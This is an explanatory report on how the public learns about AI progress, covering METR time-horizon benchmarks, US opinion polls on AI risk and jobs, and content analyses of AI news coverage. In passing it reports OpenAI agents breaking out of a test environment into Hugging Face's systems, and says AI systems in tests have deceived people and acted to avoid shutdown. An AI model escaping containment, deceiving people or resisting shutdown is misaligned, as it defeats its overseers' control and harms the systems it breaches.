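# Public understanding of AI progress: where people get their information and how alarm spreads

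## What the public has to judge, and from which sources

Public understanding of AI progress is what people outside the field believe about what AI can do, how it affects their lives and what dangers it poses. Few of them ever see the newest systems at work. Most learn about AI second-hand, through news coverage, surveys of experts, official forecasts and first-person accounts. These accounts are essays, posts or interviews in which someone reports what they have seen of AI from the inside. People who have used chatbots also draw on that experience.

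These sources can seem to contradict one another even when none is wrong, because they contain different kinds of claim. In September 2026, for example, a reader might come across a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) put that line in its headline. In November the same reader might see a newspaper report that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A friend might mention a large 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of human power, at 5%. The reader might then look up a government report and find several possible futures without odds for any of them.

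### Capability, impact and catastrophe

A capability claim is a statement about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. Claims about the present are the quickest to settle, since someone can set the task and look at the result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof, made with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line. Claims about the future cannot be settled until their date. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would come in 2027. By the end of that year anyone will be able to check, but people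 who have not agreed beforehand on what would count as an explosion will probably still disagree.

Impact claims are about what AI does to jobs, prices, security or daily life. Some can be settled within days, as in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Effects on employment or prices take months or years to appear in statistics, and economists then have to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over the same period. Early figures also depend heavily on who supplies them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Outside investigators,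 working from test scores, put the company's overall pace at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The first figure measures employees' output and the second the company's pace, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different impression of the company.

A catastrophe claim is a statement about the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Only the disaster itself would confirm it directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, but humanity would probably survive whether the true figure were 10% or 0.1%. A nearer date helps only a little. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones describes this position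 as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts that chance at 20%, another puts it at 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If the six months pass quietly, the observer's trust in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 45%, since both thought a quiet period was likely. Evidence about steps on the way, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research or whether agents evade the people who run them, can move opinion sooner.

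Small differences in wording matter in these claims. A *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Hindustan Times describes the view that AI will cause human extinction as fringe among industry experts. That is compatible with a survey in which the typical researcher gives a 5% chance that it could. Alarming accounts, meaning those whose main message is that AI poses a serious and near danger (whether or not this is true), often mix different kinds of claim. Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and warned of extinction in the same series of posts. If the prediction came true, it would lend the warning some support, but the warning also assumes that people will fail to control such systems.

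### How researchers measure progress

Most public evidence about AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The best-known measure of this sort is the time horizon, created by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

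METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do over a hundred tasks, and times them. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In its usual form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon: with k = 1, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time is only a quarter of h.

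The time horizons of AI models have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces them from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week and the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

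METR's time horizon is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person about two hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person. Nor does the success rate apply to everything a person could do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. METR compares the model with someone like a new hire, who lacks an experienced employee's background. The 50% is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

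Critics think METR's chart has far more influence than it deserves. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a 50% success standard ignores it. METR replies that the time horizon at 80% success follows a very similar trend. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the artificial tasks and the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times set the scale. These objections mostly concern the level of the line, and its upward slope could be right even if they are valid. Naam also disputes the slope in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

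METR has moved some way towards the critics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November 2026 update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of capabilities. Headlines about a week of human work and about models that fall short of an employee can therefore both be accurate at the same time. AI has improved very fast on work that a machine can mark, but how far the gains carry over to work that needs judgment remains in dispute.

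### Why a layperson cannot easily check

The obvious way to judge AI is to try a chatbot, as about half of US adults had done by early 2026, but this tests only the product they use. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, software that supplies tools and lets the model work through many steps, and adjusts that software to the model. Someone using a free chatbot is using a different system, often a smaller model with tighter limits, perhaps under a similar name. Few users have a week-long programming task to try, or the skills to grade the result.

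A test can distinguish two systems only if at least one of them fails some of its tasks, and the strongest models now fail few, a problem researchers call saturation. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so, as Lee points out, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an enlarged version of the test, doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. Other tests are also saturating. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how models perform without written-out reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had done so on four. Kinniment,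 Shetty and colleagues titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

The companies also have systems that nobody outside can try. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic in 2026 and learned of three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the "twice as fast" headlines, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them because the details could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Two weeks later OpenAI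 published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small speed-up in its own progress. The companies may really differ, but outsiders can't find out because the material that would settle it is confidential.

### Who makes the sources, how fast, and with what interest

| Source | Who produces it | Usual speed | Interest of the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person account | Current or former insiders, founders, investors | Minutes to days | Reputation, company shares or a cause; sometimes a career at risk |
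| News report | Reporters and editors, often working from other outlets | Hours to days | An audience, and a name for accuracy |
| Expert survey | Academics and research groups | Months | Publication; many respondents earn their living from AI |
| Official forecast | Governments and international bodies | Months to years | Support for policy, and caution about being wrong in public |
| Personal use | The user, with a product that a company chose to offer | Immediate | The company wants a paying customer |

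The fastest sources are checked the least, and slower ones can be out of date by the time they are published. The time horizon is doubling every three or four months, so a survey that takes a year to run and publish describes opinions about systems that are several doublings old.

The sources are also less independent of one another than the table suggests. AI companies have supplied most of the detail about the technology and its risks, as ETV Bharat observes, and the outsiders who check them need their cooperation. METR takes no money from the companies but does take free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's Anthropic report, who declined it. METR disclosed this itself and has since tightened its rules, which counts in its favour, but companies can still withdraw its access.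 News organisations have interests too. Mother Jones tells its readers that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Some readers learned of METR's measurement third-hand, from news reports based on other news reports. Newsroom America summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article about METR's update. Faisal took the working-week figure from *The Information*, under a headline that omits both the 50% success rate and the emphasis on software.

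People also judge AI by using it. Sean Byrnes, who coaches heads of technology start-ups, told the *Wall Street Journal* that none of the dozen or so he spoke with at an event in September took the threat to humanity seriously, and that chief executives see AI's mistakes up close. Those mistakes are good evidence about how current products handle ordinary work, but weak evidence about systems that companies have not released or about what will exist in three years.

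### What a view counts

Reports of viral warnings usually lead with the number of views, which is how many times a post appeared on a screen. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who sees a post on a computer and then on a phone counts twice, and people who look at their own posts count as well. X tells software developers that the figure is not the number of unique users. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives over 170 million views for Coxon's post. If the average account saw the post three times, that would mean fewer than 60 million accounts, but X does not publish the real average. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post to the end or believed it. The count leaves out people who saw the post embedded in other websites or on television.

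A burst of views may well change an issue's salience, which is how high it ranks among a person's concerns, as distinct from what the person believes about it. Christopher Benek, a minister in Miami, told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 that a member of the congregation found the subject "next level" because it was suddenly everywhere in the press. That remark is about prominence and doesn't show whether the member thought AI was any more dangerous than a month before.

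Public attention to AI has come in bursts, among them:

- **March 2023:** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023:** Leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **September 2024:** William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, tells a US Senate committee of having lost faith in the company's judgment.
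- **March 2025:** METR publishes its first time-horizon chart.
- **April 2025:** The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril", and Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" spreads online.
- **March 2026:** The documentary *The AI Doc* opens to mixed reviews.
- **May 2026:** METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sets off alarm on X.
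- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and the risk of extinction becomes a subject for television news and late-night comedy.

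## What polls show about public beliefs and where people get them

Opinion polls are the main evidence on what the wider public thinks about AI progress. A poll's reliability depends first on how the pollster finds respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up on their own, and its results can be badly wrong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of US adults and leaves out opt-in polls for this reason. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

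### Where people learn about AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults, partly about where they get information on AI. The most common sources were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, respondents tended to trust university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause, so it has a stake in the answers, though the questions about sources are less open to bias than those about danger.

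Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the United States, 6% of people use them for news, the same as a year earlier. Use ranges from 4% in the UK to 14% in South Korea. About a fifth of people worldwide trust chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trust the news in general. In the UK, only 6% trust chatbots. These figures are from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a yearly survey of news habits in many countries, as reported by Press Gazette.

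People consult AI far more often for questions that are not about news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults in March, found that 51% had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. That would include someone who asked ChatGPT how dangerous AI is, though they might well not call it reading the news. Only 21% think they can trust what AI tells them at least most of the time.

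Some beliefs about AI predate all of these sources. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing work to self-driving trucks, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, and added that "people relate to that". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him in its report on a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

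### Pace

In that survey, of October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February but let people answer "not sure". *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for too quickly, 19% for the right pace, 2% for too slowly and 16% for not sure. The polls were eight months apart, so the comparison is loose, but people without a firm opinion seem to tend to choose "about right" when they can't answer "not sure". Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that on some AI questions the "not sure" share reaches the high teens or low twenties.

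The gap between the parties is wider in some polls than in others. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. In a YouGov (2026) survey from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said the same. President Trump spent part of the autumn arguing against a slowdown, which may have made Republicans less likely to hold this view, but the two polls also differ in method and wording.

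None of these answers is a claim about what AI can do. People who answer "too fast" are comparing AI with what they think society can cope with, and they can hold that opinion without knowing what the newest systems do. Quinnipiac came closer to measuring perceptions of progress in March, when it asked about expectations: 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast.

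What people say they want done about AI depends on the options a poll offers. In a September poll by the London firm Public First for *Politico*, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to go on and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September successor to the March survey, offered four options. In that poll, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Some of the people who pick "pause" over "continue" probably want something milder than a pause.

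### The general mood

The answers pollsters offer matter even more when the question is whether AI is good or bad. Gallup, which has surveyed Americans on AI with Bentley University since 2023, lets people say that it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also includes a middle answer, for people who are equally concerned and excited. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania that asked about the next decade in the United States. Almost everyone took a side in an Ipsos poll for ABC and *The Washington Post*, according to the ABC News text carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

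| Poll, all of US adults in 2026 | What people rated | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June, 3,488 people | Concern against excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May, 3,270 people | Harm against good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March, 1,330 people | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 41% (all other answers) | 17% |
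| Quinnipiac University Poll, March, 1,397 people | Harm against good in day-to-day life | 55% | No such option | 34% |
| The Pulse of NH, October, 2,545 people | Good or bad for society | 57% | No such option | 42% |

The share of Americans who view AI favourably ranges from 9% to 42% depending on the poll, but unfavourable views are more common in every poll. Roser draws the same conclusion from a nearly identical set of surveys. Strong opinions are also mostly negative. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

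The trends are less clear than the levels. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so opinion either worsened sharply or hardly changed, depending on the starting year. Quinnipiac's comparable figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% that September. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Most of the rise among those over 30 came in the first two years, but the share among adults under 30 is still rising and in 2026 passed half for the first time, at 55%. Part of Pew's long-term rise may come from a change in wording, since the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition.

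### Jobs, and the gap between society and self

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup found that 79% expect this within ten years, up from 73% in 2025, and Pew found that 71% expect it within twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. When Quinnipiac asked without a time limit, the share rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. Members of Gen Z, born from 1997 on, were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%.

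Worry falls by more than half when people are asked about their own jobs. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Workers in a YouGov poll for CBS News expected AI to make their own work easier but to cut the number of jobs overall (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

Beyond jobs, too, people see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 49% rated AI as highly risky for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. About a quarter expected large benefits for society, and about a quarter expected them for themselves.

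Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people would sooner predict a tougher labour market than picture themselves losing out in it. She may be right, but the two answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the 70% who expect fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the 69% who are not worried about theirs. The gap may also partly reflect people's sources, since they know their own work first-hand and the labour market mostly from the news.

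### What people know

Beliefs about what current AI systems do can be checked, while predictions about jobs in 2036 can't be yet, and the public is fairly well informed about the everyday failings of chatbots. Eom and colleagues asked people about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. Three-quarters of respondents agreed that an AI can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and two-thirds rejected the idea that an internet connection solves the problem. More than half said an AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 18% thought that a well-written prompt always gets a true answer.

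People are less sure about what AI systems do on their own initiative. In the same survey, 42% agreed that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do". Nine months later, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's survey included a 16-item test of what AI can already do. Most people knew that it can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. People seem to know most about the abilities they can see in products, whereas the evidence for deception comes mostly from laboratories.

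Confidence is a poor guide to knowledge, and many people who are confident they can spot AI-generated videos have already been fooled by one. Quinnipiac asked people whether they were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, and whether they had ever shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Among Gen Z, 76% were confident and 38% had shared one. Among people born before 1946, 21% were confident and 12% had shared one. Young people surely see and share more videos, so their higher sharing rate does not mean they are worse at spotting fakes.

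### Four questions about extinction

Headlines in 2026 gave very different figures for how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which 27% thought extinction likely. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarized the Public First survey as finding that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac's own headline gave 73%.

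| Source | Who answered, in 2026 | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| The Blaze | 2,064 adults online, 13–15 September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults by telephone, September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
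| The Pulse of NH | Adults on a randomly recruited panel, 9–13 October | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of extinction | 33% high risk |

These polls disagree less than the headlines suggest. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival and might call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. The 73% and 63% figures both include such people. Counting only the strongest answers gives a much narrower range: 27% (likely), 33% (high risk), 37% (significant or almost certain) and 38% (very concerned).

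The polls also differed in timing, sample and context, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Jain's poll came before the September warnings from Anthropic employees and covered only registered voters, while the rest came during or after the warnings. In the ABC poll, extinction was one item in a list of risks, below the hacking of secure computers (73% high risk) and the loss of many jobs (65%), and respondents may have rated it lower by comparison. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question in the same week.

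Not all of these respondents have a machine takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Someone concerned about human survival could therefore be thinking of a terrorist who uses a chatbot. It is also unclear how literally to take the 17% who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, since people who really believed this would presumably treat little else as important.

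### Belief without salience

Jain's poll suggests that people with such beliefs do not treat AI as more pressing than others do. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with the 6% of all voters who ranked AI that high. Rounding makes the 7% a rough estimate, but the difference still seems small.

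Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, explained this by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compared it with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt the Republicans until it happened.

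The magazine's phrase "don't care" overstates the data. Respondents could choose only two issues, which left little room for AI beside prices, health care or immigration. The question about extinction gave no date, and someone who expects it in 2100 may reasonably vote based on rent. When AP-NORC asked in October how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control, about eight in ten said extremely or very important. Respondents to that question didn't have to choose AI over other issues, which is why the figure is so much higher than 6%.

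### Does using AI change what people think of it?

Americans' use of AI has grown quickly, and their attitudes toward it have soured over much the same period. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults used chatbots every day by February 2026. In Gallup's polling, 70% now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and the share who think AI does more harm than good has also grown.

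Countries show a similar pattern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup polled 37 countries, and that in 34 of them more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). These country-level results don't show whether the people who use AI are the same people who worry about it.

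Within one country, people's answers vary with how much they think they know. In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked all respondents to rate their own knowledge of AI.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 79% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Very or somewhat excited | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
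| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |

People who feel well informed are both more excited and more intensely concerned than people who feel they know hardly anything. The first column is based on only about 200 people, so its figures could be off by about nine points in either direction. That margin of error is much too small to explain the gap in excitement between the two groups.

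People who score well on tests of AI knowledge differ from people who say they know a lot about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the 24% of adults who got at least 12 of the 16 items right used AI about as much as everyone else. The lowest scorers were more likely never to have tried it (29%), but among people who had, heavier use was not associated with a better score. Possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI according to 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers. Frequent users and self-described experts resembled the low scorers in being more open to a large role for technology companies. Among daily users, 39% supported unrestricted development, the same share as among low scorers.

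The institute takes this as a sign that knowing more about AI makes people healthily sceptical, but the test's answer key makes that hard to judge. The test counted it as correct to believe that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Some systems have done both in tests, but people who know this probably heard it from someone worried about AI, so the test may partly measure exposure to warnings. High scorers were also older, more often college-educated and better paid than average.

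Income also makes Quinnipiac's data harder to interpret. In households with incomes above $200,000, 62% of employed people use AI at work, and 52% of all adults expect it to do more good than harm in daily life. In households below $50,000, the figures are 11% and 26%. Using AI may make people more hopeful, or having a secure, well-paid job may make people more likely both to use AI and to be hopeful about it. White-collar workers use AI at work far more than blue-collar workers (49% against 18%) and are more hopeful about its effect on daily life, but more of them worry about their own jobs (32% against 22%). They may be learning from using AI how much of their work it can do, but it is equally plausible that AI simply threatens office work more.

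### What a single poll cannot show about cause

A single poll can show that two things are correlated but not which one causes the other. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 40% of people who accept continued development of expert-level AI under current conditions use AI daily, while 30% of those who don't accept it have never used AI. Using AI may have reassured the first group, or worry may have kept the second from trying it. The accepting group is also 64% male and has a much higher share of technology workers than the population, so part of the link may come from differences between the groups that predate their use of AI.

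Repeated polls can show roughly when opinion changed, but they are less useful for explaining why. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare, and names two YouGov series as exceptions. In one, YouGov has asked working Americans since January 2021 how worried they are that their work could be automated. In the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov updates both twice a year, so they can date a change in opinion to within about six months. Dozens of things that might explain the change, such as new models, layoffs and viral posts, will have happened in that time.

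The make-up of a group also changes between polls. NORC's figures imply that at least 13% of adults began using AI in everyday life between April and November 2025. If these newcomers were warier than earlier users, average worry among users would have risen even if nobody changed their mind. Pollsters can rule that out only by surveying the same people again. To learn whether chatbots calm or alarm people, researchers would have to choose at random who gets one.

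## What studies of news coverage find

News coverage is an obvious possible cause of changes in public opinion about AI. Dozens of studies have examined AI news through content analysis, which means sorting a large sample of texts by topic, tone or source and counting the results. Some conclude that reporters follow the industry's agenda and repeat its promises, while others find the coverage cautious, negative or even alarmist.

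### How a content analysis works

In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied how leading US newspapers covered AI shortly before ChatGPT's release. They searched a database for articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, and kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph.

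Trained readers, known as coders, then answer a list of questions, called a coding scheme, about every article. The scheme for the three newspapers had 40 items, including whether the benefits or the costs of AI dominated, whom the article cited, and whether it used the language of hype (grand expectations) or of disappointment (AI falling short of earlier expectations).

Two coders may not agree on what counts as mostly positive, so researchers have them code some of the same articles separately and then measure how well they match. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

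α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement that the researchers observe and D_e is the disagreement they would expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. The three graduate students who coded the 208 articles generally scored above 0.80. A high alpha shows that coders apply the rules in the same way. It doesn't show that the rules capture what an ordinary reader would notice.

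Labeling articles by hand is slow, so many recent studies use language models instead. Researchers check a model against a small sample labeled by people and usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that it finds). The scores depend heavily on the task. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort harms from news articles in six countries into seven broad types of risk, and it scored 0.90. In the same team's 27-country study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the model had a longer list of categories and scored only 0.60, although two human coders had agreed almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.97). The team then kept only the six of its 12 main categories in which GPT-4o had found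 at least 70% of the cases that people had found.

### Who speaks in AI news

The best-known study of sources, *An Industry-Led Debate*, is now mostly of historical interest. In 2018, Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Industry products, announcements or initiatives prompted nearly 60% of the articles. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice the share from universities. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* gives the one-third figure as a share of articles, but the researchers' later work gives it as a share of individual sources.

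More recent evidence suggests that reporters still rely on the industry. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined AI articles in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, while 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The articles tended to present industry staff simply as experts, while one described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat covered one newspaper for three months and measured something different from the British study, so these figures don't show that the industry's share has doubled since 2018.

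The academics whom reporters turn to often have ties to AI companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* traced news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people accounted for at least 70% of the mentions. The ties may not be the cause of the extra coverage, since companies also hire academics who are already famous.

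Reporters told Reuters Institute researchers that they keep going back to the same people because deadlines are short and someone who has already given a good quote is a safe choice. Some also admitted to taking quotes from press releases and other outlets' articles. A claim that appears in five newspapers may therefore come from a single interview.

Articles that rely on sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion are much more positive. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of the 52 articles citing only such sources stressed benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that cited only other people or nobody. Part of this gap must come from the kind of article, because a reporter covering a product launch will call the maker and a columnist attacking the industry may call nobody. Journalists can also be critical when they cite only sources with a stake. In *The New York Times*, 38%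 of such articles stressed costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. People who had left technology companies were much more critical than those still there, and 56% of the articles that cited a former employee stressed costs.

### Does the press lean to hype or to alarm?

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen argued in May 2024 that the main problem with AI coverage is that it is too credulous. Many computer scientists complain of endless stories about killer robots, and the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic" in which speculation about extinction crowds out present harms. Nielsen acknowledges such stories but thinks they are not typical. A Canadian study found technology news "techno-optimistic", and a review of 30 studies found that most reported largely positive coverage with an economic focus.

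Other researchers have found the reverse. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, detected a shift towards caution and perhaps alarm. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI published in 12 English-language newspapers between January 2022 and September 2024. They asked two language models for the moral of each story. In North America the morals tended to be about risk, scepticism and greed, while newspapers in China, India and the Middle East emphasised progress and cooperation more.

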